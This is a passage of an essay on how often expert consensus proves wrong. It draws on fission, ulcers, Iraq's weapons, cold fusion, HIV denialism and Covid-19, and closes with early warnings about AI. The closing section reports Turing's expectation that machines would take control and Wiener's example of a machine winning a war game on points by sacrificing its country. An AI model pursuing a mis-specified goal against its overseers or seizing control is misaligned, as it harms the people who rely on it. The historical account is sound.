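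Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He wanted £2,000 to test all 92 known elements. The chemist and Zionist leader Chaim Weizmann tried to raise the money but failed. The physicist Patrick Blackett told Szilard he would have no luck with "such fantastic ideas" in England. After a visit to Rutherford's laboratory, Szilard told his friend Edward Teller, "I was thrown out of Rutherford's office." Oxford gave him a fellowship soon afterwards, so his career did not suffer much, but nobody carried out the systematic search he wanted.

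The historian Alex Wellerstein went through the patent on his blog Restricted Data and concluded that physicists of the time had good reason to dismiss Szilard's scheme, even if their reaction looks unreasonable now. He found that the patent relied on heavy forms of the neutron that nobody had observed. One of the reactions Szilard proposed, in beryllium, would have used up energy instead of releasing it. The plan he took to Rutherford used charged particles, which Rutherford knew to be hopelessly inefficient. Szilard then turned to beryllium and later to indium, but both failed. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent.

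That same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, an element a little over half as heavy. Over Christmas, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two and released about 200 million electronvolts. Physicists had been splitting uranium since 1934 without realising it, taking the fragments for new elements heavier than uranium. The chemist Ida Noddack had suggested that the nucleus might be breaking into large pieces. As Badash and colleagues explain, hardly anyone considered this because nobody had seen a nucleus throw off anything bigger than a helium nucleus.

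After that, physicists changed their minds quickly. Bohr struck his forehead and said, "Oh, what fools we have been!" In Berkeley, Robert Oppenheimer gave a colleague a supposed proof that fission was impossible, but a few hours later he saw the pulses on an oscilloscope. Within minutes he was suggesting that fission should release neutrons, and he was soon talking about bombs. Any well-equipped laboratory could repeat the experiment in a day or two, so nobody had to wait for a respected colleague to change their mind first, as people do in a threshold model.

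Around the beginning of February 1939, Szilard asked his colleagues in America to keep secret the possibility that fission could sustain a chain reaction. The physicist Isidor Rabi passed this on to Enrico Fermi, the leading expert on neutrons, who replied, "Nuts!" Rabi and Szilard went to ask him why, and Fermi said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Rabi answered that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Szilard later wrote that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

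Szilard borrowed $2,000 from a friend to rent a gram of radium. On 3 March 1939, he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons from fission in one afternoon. Fermi also found them in his experiment, and by April teams in Paris and New York had measured between 2 and 3.5 neutrons per fission. Fermi agreed to hold back his results until a French team published theirs.

People who worry about AI often retell this conversation. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, for example, includes it on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Rabi's point is sound, since a 10% chance of disaster justifies a great deal of caution whether or not the disaster happens. But the story is poor evidence that sceptics' estimates are usually too low. Szilard had also hoped for a chain reaction in beryllium and in indium, and nobody has had any reason to remember any sceptic who correctly dismissed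 those ideas.

Governments took longer than physicists to change their minds. In April 1939 Bohr argued that separating enough uranium-235, the rare form that fissions most easily, would take "the entire efforts of a country". Henry Tizard, the British government's chief scientific adviser, thought that nobody could make a bomb. In the United States, a letter from Einstein reached President Roosevelt in October 1939, and early the next year the government made its first official grant, of $6,000. The British changed their minds after Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated in spring 1940 that a bomb needed a few kilograms of uranium-235 instead of tons. Fermi's team started the first controlled chain reaction on 2 December 1942, four years after Hahn's discovery. The bomb project cost two billion dollars, so Bohr was nearly right about the effort.

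### Stomach ulcers

Doctors in the early twentieth century blamed stomach ulcers on stress and diet, and prescribed bed rest and bland food. Later they blamed stomach acid. Drugs that suppressed acid healed most ulcers, which seemed to confirm the theory, but the ulcers usually came back when patients stopped treatment. An independent panel convened by the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, describes this earlier view in *Helicobacter pylori in Peptic Ulcer Disease* (1994).

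In 1982 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, and Barry Marshall, a doctor still in training, isolated a spiral bacterium, later named *Helicobacter pylori*, from the stomach lining of patients with ulcers. Marshall proposed that the infection caused most ulcers and that antibiotics could cure them. Many specialists did not believe that bacteria could live in so much acid, and in 1983 the organisers of an Australian gastroenterology conference turned down his paper. The following year he drank a culture of the bacteria and developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, but not an ulcer. The experiment therefore supported his claim that the bacteria caused inflammation, but not his claim that they caused ulcers.

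Some of the doubts were justified. Most people who carry the bacterium never get an ulcer, and researchers had no animal in which to reproduce the disease. The bacteria might have moved into tissue that something else had damaged. To rule this out, researchers had to kill the bacteria and see whether the ulcers returned. In 1988, Marshall and colleagues published a double-blind trial with 100 patients. Within a year, ulcers came back in 84% of the patients who were still infected and 21% of those who were not. Other teams got similar results, and in 1994 the NIH panel reported that fewer than 10% of patients relapsed within a year of losing the infection.

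The panel met in February 1994, twelve years after the discovery, and recommended antibiotics for every infected ulcer patient, including those with a first ulcer. But it found no convincing link between the bacterium and indigestion in people without ulcers, and it did not recommend treating the infection to prevent stomach cancer. A Canadian conference followed in 1997. *Canadian Helicobacter pylori Consensus Conference* (Hunt and Thomson, 1998), its report, described a "profound change in ulcer management". Marshall and Warren received the Nobel Prize in 2005.

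Some writers on the history of medicine reject the popular story that a hostile profession ignored two outsiders for more than a decade. The physician Kimball Atwood argued in 2004 that specialists took up the idea quickly, tested it and accepted it once they had good trials. The dates largely support him. *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published Marshall and Warren's findings in 1983 and 1984. Part of the delay was technical, because single drugs rarely cleared the infection and doctors had to find combinations that did. A two-week course of three drugs eventually cleared it in about 90% of patients.

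Part of the delay may still have had a social cause. If colleagues think an idea is absurd, its supporters have more trouble getting money and staff to test it, so the evidence that would change people's minds arrives later. Szilard had the same problem with his £2,000. In both cases evidence changed people's minds, but their earlier opinions had affected how soon anyone collected it.

### Iraq's weapons

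In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint report. They judged, mostly with high confidence, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. But The Vindicator's *INTELLIGENCE Report* quotes the same document as admitting, "We lack specific information on many key aspects" of the weapons programmes.

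Inside the government, the State Department's intelligence bureau was not persuaded that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. Specialists at the Department of Energy thought that some aluminium tubes, which the CIA believed were for enriching uranium, were more likely for rockets. These dissenters were able to record their objections in the estimate, but they did not change its conclusion. Others may have been punished. A reading list in the Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) includes a news report that CIA analysts who had concerns about a faulty source were "forced to leave".

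The source was an Iraqi living in Germany, code-named Curveball, who claimed to have worked on mobile laboratories for biological weapons. In early 2004 President George W. Bush appointed a commission under former senator Charles Robb and judge Laurence Silberman to find out what had gone wrong. According to passages of its findings quoted by 911plus, the case for Iraqi biological weapons depended mainly on Curveball, who had made up his story. The Defense Intelligence Agency had not tried to check his reliability. 911plus also quotes the commission's finding that the analysts discounted signs of trouble with him that appeared well before the October estimate.

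The agency had circulated almost a hundred reports from Curveball, so an analyst reading the files would have seen what looked like a lot of evidence. This resembles an informational cascade, except that people in a cascade reason correctly from what they can see, while the analysts mistakenly counted one man's evidence many times.

Analysts also built judgments on top of earlier judgments, which the Senate Intelligence Committee called layering in its 2004 inquiry. Suppose analysts are 80% sure that a factory makes a nerve agent. If it does, they are 80% sure that trucks outside are collecting it, and if that is also true, 80% sure that the army has it. The chance that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. But if each new report treats the previous conclusion as settled, the last one will still say 80%. The letter that opens the Robb-Silberman Commission's *Report to the President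 of the United States* (2005) lists among the main causes the agencies' similar failure to make clear how much of their analysis rested on assumptions. The president's daily briefings made this worse, with "attention-grabbing headlines and repetition of questionable data".

United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and had found no stockpiles by the time the United States invaded in March 2003. This did little to change the official view, since analysts who believed that Iraq was hiding its weapons could take the failure to find them as a sign that they were well hidden. After the invasion, an American team searched the country and found no stockpiles either. On 31 March 2005, about two and a half years after the estimate, the commission reported that the agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their prewar judgments.

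As with fission and ulcers, evidence settled the matter, although collecting it required an army. It is less clear whether social pressure had created the consensus. The Robb-Silberman Commission found no sign that the agencies had distorted the evidence and concluded that the analysts had told the president what they believed. If so, this was not preference falsification. The commission recommended that policymakers push analysts harder, but the Carnegie Endowment objected that the White House might have caused the problem by already pushing them too hard. The commission could not settle that dispute because it had no authority to examine how politicians had used the intelligence.

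The experts in this case overstated a danger, whereas Rutherford and Fermi had understated one. If past failures are a reason to distrust official reassurance about AI, they are also a reason to distrust official alarm.

### How often established practices fail a test

People remember these cases because the experts were wrong. Lists of expert mistakes also tend to include most AI researchers' years-long dismissal of neural networks and, more recently, errors about Covid-19. Such lists are rarely made for unremarkable judgments that experts got right. Estimating how often a consensus fails requires choosing a set of accepted beliefs without knowing how they turned out, then checking all of them.

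*A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed every original article that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010. According to Advisory Board's *146 common practices we should reconsider* (2013), 1,344 of the articles examined a medical practice, but only 363 of these (27%) tested one that doctors already used. Among those 363 articles, 146 (40%) found that the practice was no better than what it had replaced or than doing less, 38% confirmed it, and 22% were inconclusive. Excluding the inconclusive ones, slightly more than half of the tests went against the existing practice. Vinay Prasad, the lead researcher, told American Medical News (2013) that the practices that failed had not been overtaken by better ones but "never worked."

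The result shows that an ineffective practice can become standard care with the support of specialists and official guidelines. It does not show that 40% of medicine is wrong, because researchers usually run large trials on practices they already doubt, not on ones that clearly work, such as setting broken legs. Editors may also prefer surprising results to reassuring ones.

These choices can have a large effect. Suppose doctors use 1,000 practices, of which 100 don't work. If researchers test 60 of those 100 and 90 of the other 900, 60 of the 150 trials, or 40%, will contradict standard care, although only 10% of all practices don't work.

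The true rate could be lower than 40%, but it could also be higher, because many weak practices never get a proper test. *The reversal of cardiology practices* reports that only 11% of the recommendations in American heart guidelines rest on the best grade of evidence, and 48% on the lowest grade, which is largely expert opinion. A trial that contradicts a practice may also be wrong, and doctors don't always stop using a treatment after one unfavourable result. The 40% figure therefore measures how often published tests went against accepted practice, rather than how often the profession changed its mind.

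The 40% figure from medicine is weak evidence of how often experts are wrong when they forecast what a future AI system will do. A doctor can test a drug by giving it to half of a group of patients and comparing them with the other half, but there is no comparable trial for such a forecast.

### Cold fusion and HIV

To judge whether dissent is a good sign, we also need cases in which confident dissenters were wrong. In March 1989 the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced at the University of Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature. They had passed a current through palladium electrodes in heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen called deuterium, and measured more heat than they could explain by chemistry. Physicists believed that fusion needed temperatures of millions of degrees. If the chemists were right, they had found a nearly limitless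 source of energy.

Physicists could check the claim of fusion without measuring heat, by looking for neutrons. When two deuterium nuclei fuse in the ordinary way, they release about 3.7 million electronvolts on average, and about half of the time they give off a neutron. One watt of fusion power would therefore produce about a trillion neutrons a second, enough to endanger anyone standing next to the apparatus, yet Pons and Fleischmann were in good health. Supporters could reply that this was a new kind of fusion without the neutrons, but then they had to explain both how fusion could happen at room temperature and why the neutrons were missing.

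Laboratories around the world tried the cold fusion experiment within weeks. That June, the Energy Research Advisory Board (1989), which advised the US Department of Energy, collected reports from national laboratories. In one of them, researchers who had looked for neutrons and other radiation had found none above the normal background. In July, a panel of 22 scientists from outside the government wrote in a draft that the evidence was "not persuasive", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Advisers Urge Halting Federal ‘Cold Fusion’ Research*. The board sent its final report, *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), to the energy secretary in November, eight months after the announcement.

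The Department of Energy decided against a special programme but stayed open to funding good proposals through its ordinary budget. The Christian Science Monitor's *Review Panel Finds No Proof of Cold Fusion* reported that four scientists who reviewed the Utah work found some evidence of excess heat but no proof that fusion had caused it. Supporters of cold fusion asked for another official review in 2004. According to Physics Today's *Cold Fusion Gets Chilly Encore* (2005), the reviewers found the claims no more convincing than they had been 15 years before. By then few scientists would admit to working on cold fusion, so social pressure may have held the consensus in place. However, the consensus had formed after people did the experiments.

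In the other case, a government believed the dissenters. From 1987 Peter Duesberg, a respected virologist at Berkeley, argued that HIV was harmless and that AIDS had other causes, including recreational drugs and AIDS medicines themselves. By 2000 the evidence against him was very strong. People who caught HIV from blood transfusions had developed AIDS without any of Duesberg's risk factors, and combinations of drugs that block the virus had sharply reduced deaths since 1996. In 2000 more than 5,000 scientists and doctors signed the Durban Declaration to affirm that HIV causes AIDS.

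Thabo Mbeki, then president of South Africa, nevertheless put Duesberg and other dissenters on an advisory panel. He delayed a national treatment programme and, according to the Harvard School of Public Health, claimed that the drugs were toxic and part of a Western effort to weaken his country. In *Lost Benefits* (2008), Pride Chigwedere and colleagues estimated that more than 330,000 people died between 2000 and 2005 because of the delay, and that 35,000 babies were born with HIV because the government did not give their mothers a preventive drug.

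These figures come from a model that compares what happened with what South Africa could reasonably have done. According to aidsmap, Chigwedere and colleagues assumed that the country could have treated 5% of eligible patients in 2000 and 50% by 2005, when neighbouring Botswana reached 85%. A more ambitious assumption would have given a higher death toll. The economist Nicoli Nattrass had earlier compared the country with the Western Cape, a province that defied the national policy. AIDSTruth's *New study confirms that AIDS denialism caused more than 330 000 deaths* gives her estimate as about 343,000 preventable deaths from 1999 to 2007. The two estimates cover different periods, so their close match is partly a coincidence, but both are in the hundreds of thousands.

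### Whether anyone could have told them apart

An observer could not have told which dissenters were right from their qualifications, the ridicule they met or their confidence. Duesberg and Fleischmann, who were wrong, belonged to the US National Academy of Sciences and the Royal Society respectively, while Marshall was a trainee and Szilard had no experience in the field. Both groups met plenty of ridicule. Even the two who were right differed in confidence. Marshall was sure enough to drink the bacteria, but Szilard tried to withdraw his patent in the same month that Hahn and Strassmann found the barium.

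A better sign was whether anyone had tested the claim directly. Before the late 1980s, few researchers had cleared the bacteria from ulcer patients and then checked whether the ulcers came back. Weapons inspectors had been out of Iraq for almost four years when they returned in November 2002, and the case that Iraq had biological weapons rested on a man the Americans had not checked. By contrast, dozens of laboratories repeated the cold fusion experiment within months, and the evidence that HIV causes AIDS came from several independent kinds of research.

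This test gives a less clear answer for atomic energy. In 1933 Rutherford had excellent evidence that firing protons at nuclei would never produce useful power, and he was right about that. He had almost no evidence about what neutrons would do in the heaviest elements. A careful listener could have noticed that his conclusion went further than his experiments, but could not have known that uranium would split. Beryllium and indium were open questions too, and Szilard was wrong about both. An untested consensus may turn out to be wrong, but so will most of the ideas that could overturn it.

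Comparing what experts wrote with what other people repeated would also have helped. Rutherford limited his remark to present means, but *Nature* reported it as a flat denial, and the admission of ignorance in the Iraq estimate had little effect on the president's briefings. Anyone with access to the originals could have spotted the missing qualifications before events proved the confident versions wrong. Missing qualifications are weaker evidence of error, though, because journalists and officials also drop them from true statements.

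Five cases are too few to prove any of this, and it is easy to find a sign that fits when the outcomes are already known. But if direct testing is what matters, confident claims that people could control AI far more capable than any system yet built deserve caution, and so do confident claims that they could not. Researchers can test today's systems, but like Rutherford with his protons, they may be measuring something that works differently from what comes next.

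## The Covid-19 reversals, 2020 to 2026

On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) posted a message on Twitter that began "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne" and called claims to the contrary misinformation. In December 2021, after more than five million recorded Covid-19 deaths, it said on its website that people could catch the virus from the air, both close to an infected person and across a room.

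The two statements call for different precautions. If the virus travels only in droplets that fall to the ground within a metre or two, people can protect themselves by keeping their distance and washing their hands. If it also travels in aerosols, particles small enough to float for minutes or hours, they need open windows, air filters and tightly fitting masks as well.

### A century of droplets

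*What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (Jimenez, Marr and colleagues, 2022) traces WHO's view back to Charles Chapin, the health officer of Providence, Rhode Island. For most of history people had blamed diseases on bad air. By 1910, when Chapin published *The Sources and Modes of Infection*, researchers had shown that cholera spread through water and malaria through mosquitoes. Chapin wanted people to avoid close contact with the sick, and complained that he could not teach them this while they believed in infected air. He knew of experiments in which germs had floated for hours. But people mostly caught diseases from someone nearby, which he attributed to spray from the mouth, and he proposed discarding airborne infection as a working hypothesis.

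Floating particles, like droplets, are most concentrated near the person who breathes them out, so the people standing closest run the greatest risk under either theory. Higher risk at close range is therefore not evidence for droplets over floating particles. Alexander Langmuir, who later ran the epidemiology branch of the main US public health agency, made the same mistake when he and his colleagues reduced crowding in military barracks. Fewer soldiers fell ill, and they counted this as evidence for droplets.

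Researchers who suspected airborne spread had to meet a much higher standard. To show that tuberculosis was airborne, a team piped air from a hospital ward to 150 guinea pigs for two years, publishing the results in 1962. About three a month became infected, while none did in a second group that breathed the same air after ultraviolet light had killed the bacteria. Specialists didn't widely accept that measles and chickenpox were airborne until the 1980s. Nobody had done a comparable experiment for droplets, and a review published around the start of the pandemic found no direct evidence that large droplets spread any disease.

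In July 2020 WHO was still using the wrong definition of a droplet. It put the boundary between droplets and aerosols at five microns (thousandths of a millimetre), although William Wells, a Harvard engineer, had shown in 1934 that it was closer to 100. Because mass grows with the cube of diameter, a 100-micron particle is 8,000 times as heavy as a five-micron one. The mistake seems to date from the 1960s. Tuberculosis bacteria have to reach the deepest part of the lung, which only very small particles can do, and people apparently confused the size that gets there with the size that stays in the air.

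### A choir practice and an open letter

On 10 March 2020, 61 members of a choir in Skagit Valley, Washington, met for a two-and-a-half-hour practice. One of them had what seemed to be a cold. Of the other 60, 32 soon had confirmed cases of Covid-19 and 20 had probable cases, and two people died.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, wrote in May that the singers had had many opportunities to infect each other through droplets or shared objects, but added that singing might have released aerosols. Other researchers later worked out who had been near whom and who had touched which chairs and plates, and concluded that people had inhaled the virus from the air (Greenhalgh, Ozbilgin and Contandriopoulos, 2021, *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game*).

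On 6 July 2020 Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton, who study aerosols, published an open letter backed by 239 scientists (238 by some counts). They wrote that studies had shown "beyond any reasonable doubt" that people breathe out the virus in particles small enough to stay in the air. A member of WHO's infection prevention committee told a reporter that most of the signatories were "chemists, engineers, owners of ventilation companies". Three days after the letter, WHO published a brief saying that nobody had demonstrated airborne spread outside certain hospital procedures.

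WHO then changed its position in small steps. In November 2020 it began to promote ventilation, without explaining why this would help against a virus that it had said fell to the floor. On 30 April 2021 it accepted that aerosols were important but left out the word "airborne", and a senior official admitted that the omission was deliberate. It added the word on 23 December, in its question-and-answer page *Coronavirus disease (COVID-19)* (2021). The CDC posted a page accepting airborne spread in September 2020, took it down three days later, and acknowledged in May 2021 that inhaling aerosols mattered. Neither agency did much to publicise its change of position. Schools meanwhile spent heavily on plastic screens, which do little against aerosols and can increase transmission.

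Soumya Swaminathan, WHO's departing chief scientist, said in November 2022 that the agency should have acknowledged aerosols much earlier "based on the available evidence" (The Independent, *World Health Organisation chief admits key error it made*). In April 2024 WHO and other agencies agreed to replace "droplets" and "aerosols" with "infectious respiratory particles" of any size, and to use the phrase "transmission through the air". Even this change was contentious, according to ASCP's *WHO Widens Definition Of Airborne Diseases* (2024), because hospitals might need costly isolation rooms for more diseases.

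Barry Jones, a doctor who campaigned for better protection for health workers, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) that a group of government advisers had warned on 14 April 2020 that the virus was probably spreading by aerosol, and that officials had ignored the warning. According to the inquiry's *We coped, but only just* (2026), its chair, Heather Hallett, concluded in March 2026 that the early guidance for hospitals was flawed because it had failed to consider how much the virus spread by aerosol.

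### Why it took so long

Jimenez and colleagues mainly blame history. Generations of specialists inherited Chapin's conclusion and interpreted new evidence in light of it, much as people in an informational cascade follow the choices of those before them.

Greenhalgh and colleagues stress professional standing. WHO's guidance came from a committee made up mostly of hospital doctors who specialised in infectious diseases. They favoured evidence-based medicine, which ranks randomised trials above other evidence. Aerosol researchers relied on physics, animal experiments and reconstructions of outbreaks, which rank near the bottom in that approach. But when committee members published their case for droplet transmission, they cited little more than one infected family, one hospital patient and one flight on which nobody caught the virus.

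The two explanations are compatible but not independent. Trish Greenhalgh worked on both papers, and Morawska was one of Jimenez's co-authors, so participants in the dispute were explaining why their opponents were wrong. Greenhalgh and colleagues also studied public documents without interviewing the committee, which limits what they could learn about its members' private views.

A dispute in Quebec gives some evidence that experts believed what they said in public. In June 2020 the province's director of public health barred health workers from wearing N95 masks, which filter out aerosols, except during a few procedures. The nurses' union went to a labour tribunal and said there was no shortage of the masks, and the health minister later confirmed this. The tribunal ruled for the nurses in March 2021. Soon after, 109 health professionals, mostly doctors and nurses with a background in infectious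 diseases, wrote a public letter disputing the science behind the ruling. They had little reason to write it unless they believed what it said.

If so, preference falsification explains little of the original error, though it may explain more of the delay in correcting it. Jimenez and colleagues quote an adviser to a national government who said privately that officials needed an approach that would let them "save face".

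Japan reached a different conclusion early on. Its health officers traced each infection back to where the patient had caught the virus, and found that a small share of patients caused most new infections, often in crowded rooms with poor ventilation. On 9 March 2020 the government asked people to avoid closed spaces, crowds and close conversation. Greenhalgh and colleagues attribute Japan's different conclusion partly to the weaker position of evidence-based medicine there. Better data is at least as good an explanation, because officials who look for infections only among a patient's close contacts will miss evidence that the disease spreads in other ways.

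### The case for the institution

Peter Sandman, who advises organisations on how to communicate about risk, wrote in *Why Did It Take the World Health Organization So Long to Acknowledge* (2022) that WHO sees its scientific role as certifying what most experts already agree on. He thought that most public health experts favoured the droplet theory of transmission in the first months of the pandemic, and that WHO therefore reported their view accurately. An agency that endorsed every promising minority theory would often be wrong, and governments would soon stop relying on it.

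WHO also had reason to fear a false alarm. It had warned about bird flu, SARS and MERS, none of which became a pandemic. Swine flu did become one in 2009, but it was so mild that European politicians accused the agency of promoting a "fake pandemic" to help sell vaccines. In early 2020 the world was short of protective equipment, and saying the virus was airborne would have meant telling millions of health workers that their masks were inadequate. Keeping a distance also reduces airborne infection, so the official advice did some good even though the theory behind it was wrong.

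These are good reasons for caution, but they don't justify a message that began with the word "FACT". The Japanese government admitted that it didn't have enough evidence and asked people to take precautions anyway. WHO could have done the same, since opening a window is easy and uses up no masks. Sandman adds that an organisation that starts out too certain finds it harder to change its mind. In 2005 his wife, Jody Lanard, drafted six guidelines for WHO on communicating during outbreaks. Its member states adopted five and rejected the one about acknowledging mistakes and apologising for them.

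### Masks for the public

Officials reversed their advice on masks much faster. On 29 February 2020 Jerome Adams, the US surgeon general, told Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks because they were "NOT effective" for the general public, and added that health workers needed them. On 3 April the CDC recommended cloth face coverings for everyone, and WHO followed in June.

Many people concluded that officials had lied to protect supplies. Anthony Fauci, then the most prominent government scientist in the United States, said in June that the shortage had influenced the advice. But in a private email of 5 February, released the following year, he had told a former health secretary that ordinary shop-bought masks were not really effective at keeping out the virus. His private and public views matched, at least at that point. The CDC said it changed its advice because people without symptoms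 could spread the virus, so a mask might protect others even if it did little for the wearer.

The new position also lacked decisive trial evidence. A 2023 review for Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, found that masks probably made little or no difference in trials among the general public. Cochrane's editor-in-chief then said that people had misread the review and that its results were inconclusive. Officials had replaced one confident message with its opposite, though the evidence for either was not very strong.

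### Where the virus came from

On 19 February 2020 *The Lancet* published a statement by 27 scientists who condemned "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin". The next month five scientists wrote in a *Nature Medicine* paper known as "Proximal Origin" that they did not believe any laboratory-based scenario was plausible. For the following year most major newspapers treated the possibility of a laboratory leak as a fringe belief, and in February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that the virus was man-made.

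Peter Daszak, who organised the *Lancet* statement, led a group that had passed American research money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the laboratory under suspicion. The journal published a fuller disclosure of his interests in June 2021. A congressional committee later obtained private messages from the scientists who wrote the *Nature Medicine* paper. In early February 2020 its lead author, Kristian Andersen, had thought a laboratory escape very likely. He told Congress that new evidence had changed his mind. But in April, a month after publication, he was still telling colleagues that he had not fully ruled out that the virus had been grown in a laboratory. These messages are much better evidence of a gap between private and public views than anything in the airborne case.

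In May 2021, 18 scientists wrote in *Science* that an accidental release and a natural spillover from animals both "remain viable". Within two weeks, President Biden ordered an intelligence review and Facebook dropped its ban. Little direct evidence about the origin had appeared since the *Lancet* statement, so a preference cascade could plausibly explain the speed of the change. Alina Chan, one of the 18, said that scientists had been afraid of being associated with Donald Trump, who had promoted the leak theory.

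The letter did not produce a new consensus in favour of a leak. Michael Worobey, another of its signatories, published evidence in 2022 that the earliest known cases clustered around a Wuhan market that sold live animals. The 168 experts surveyed by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute for a 2024 report gave a natural origin an average probability of 77% and a research accident 21%.

Official bodies disagree too. In 2023 four US intelligence agencies leaned towards a natural origin and two towards a laboratory leak. The CIA also came to favour a leak in January 2025, with low confidence. That June, a WHO expert group said that most of the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but that China had not supplied the data needed to assess a leak. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory leak as the true origin. *Animal spillover?* (Carlson, 2026) reports that the argument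 resumed in July 2026 after the release of Fauci's pandemic diaries. The White House accused Fauci of pushing a "preferred narrative" of natural origin, according to the Times of Oman's *White House reignites COVID lab-leak debate* (2026). American virologists who depend on federal grants may now hesitate to defend a natural origin, much as some hesitated to mention a leak in 2020.

### Permission to worry

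On 27 February 2020, Jacob Falkovich told readers of his blog Putanumonit that they had his permission to prepare for the virus (Falkovich, 2020). The title of his essay, *Seeing the Smoke*, refers to the smoke-filled room experiment. Falkovich belonged to the rationalists, an online community devoted to clear thinking, many of whose members also worried about AI. Most people, he wrote, would rather get sick than be weird. He had hesitated himself. Ten days before the essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk, had asked online how markets should react to a looming pandemic. Most people who answered thought that prices should be falling, but trusted the market over their own judgement. Falkovich thought about it for a while, then sold a tenth of his shares and bought respirators and beans.

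Yudkowsky had already applied the smoke experiment to AI in a 2017 essay, arguing that there would be no alarm to make worrying about it socially acceptable. Covid-19 gave people who agreed with him a recent example. On LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum, the top comment on Falkovich's essay called the pandemic partly a "test run" for a genuine existential risk. At the end of March, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who later worked on AI safety at OpenAI, apologised to a friend whose parents had both caught the virus. Aaronson (2020) wrote in *On "armchair epidemiology"* that fear of ridicule had stopped him from warning friends adequately.

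Comments under the essay show that some readers had relied on social cues. One had assumed there was no reason to worry if the markets were calm, and started stocking up after reading the essay. Another had taken the virus less seriously because far-right websites kept bringing it up. A third doubted that Falkovich had any special skill and thought that rationalists had each other for company, like Asch's subjects when one other person in the room agreed with them.

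The comparison with AI is weaker than it looks, because people who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe disagree with many researchers in the field itself. Falkovich was mostly defying journalists and investors, and even they were changing their minds, as the stock market's 7% fall that week showed. He was not defying the experts, since WHO had declared an international emergency four weeks earlier.

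Falkovich also had case counts to extrapolate from. He wrote that infections outside China were doubling every five days, a rate at which 100 cases become 6,400 in a month. AI capabilities are also improving quickly, but there is no series of small AI catastrophes from which to extrapolate to a large one. Even a trend in cases can mislead, and one reader pointed out that Ebola had grown exponentially before levelling off. Another pointed out that six deaths among 706 infected people on a cruise ship implied a much lower death rate than Falkovich's figure of 20 times that of flu.

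Falkovich estimated that preparing for the virus with a month's dry food and disinfectant wipes would cost $100, and anyone who bought them needlessly could still eat the food. Nobody can slow AI development alone, and slowing it collectively would be expensive if the danger turned out to be small. Falkovich also expected to know within two months whether he had been right, while people who worry about AI may wait years to find out. If the virus had died out that spring, hardly anyone would now cite his essay as a lesson about AI.

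## What AI researchers thought of AI risk up to 2013

People were warning about machines taking control before John McCarthy and three colleagues coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955. Few AI researchers took up these warnings over the next half-century. For much of that time, most AI researchers also believed neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, were a dead end.

### Three early warnings

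The mathematician Alan Turing argued in a BBC radio talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), that machines could learn from experience and would soon outstrip people's "feeble powers", so people should expect them to take control at some stage. He thought that intellectuals would resist the idea because they feared for their jobs. The text came out only after his death, so few AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s can have read it.

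Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), had a much larger audience. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) warned that a machine might pursue the wrong goal too quickly for anyone to stop it. If the rules for winning a war game differed from what people wanted for their country, a machine trained on the game might win on points and sacrifice the country. He compared this to the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and nearly drowns because he can't make it stop.

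Wiener's evidence included a program that had learned to beat its programmer at draughts. The programmer, Arthur Samuel of IBM, replied in *Science* four months later that machines have no will of their own and do only what people have put into them. This doesn't really answer Wiener, since a machine can cause harm by following its instructions, as the broom does in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice".

The third warning came from I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during World War II. In a 1965 paper, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and those could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the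 last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good was more eager than afraid. His paper opens by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine soon, though in the 1990s he wrote that he suspected "survival" should be "extinction". He also thought, wrongly, that someone would probably build one before 2000. Luke Muehlhauser, who later ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group devoted to this problem, told io9 that he "stumbled across" the paper in 2010.

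Some early forecasts gave researchers reason to be wary of the subject. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, and one with "incalculable" powers some months after that. No such machine appeared in that time. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) reports that Minsky denied making the prediction.

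### The case against neural networks

A neural network is made of many simple connected units and learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of the connections. Its main rival was symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols. In July 1958 the US Navy's research office showed reporters a simulation of the perceptron, a neural network designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. The simulation correctly identified whether a square was on the left or right of an image in 97 of 100 trials. *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected later versions to walk, talk and "be conscious of its existence".

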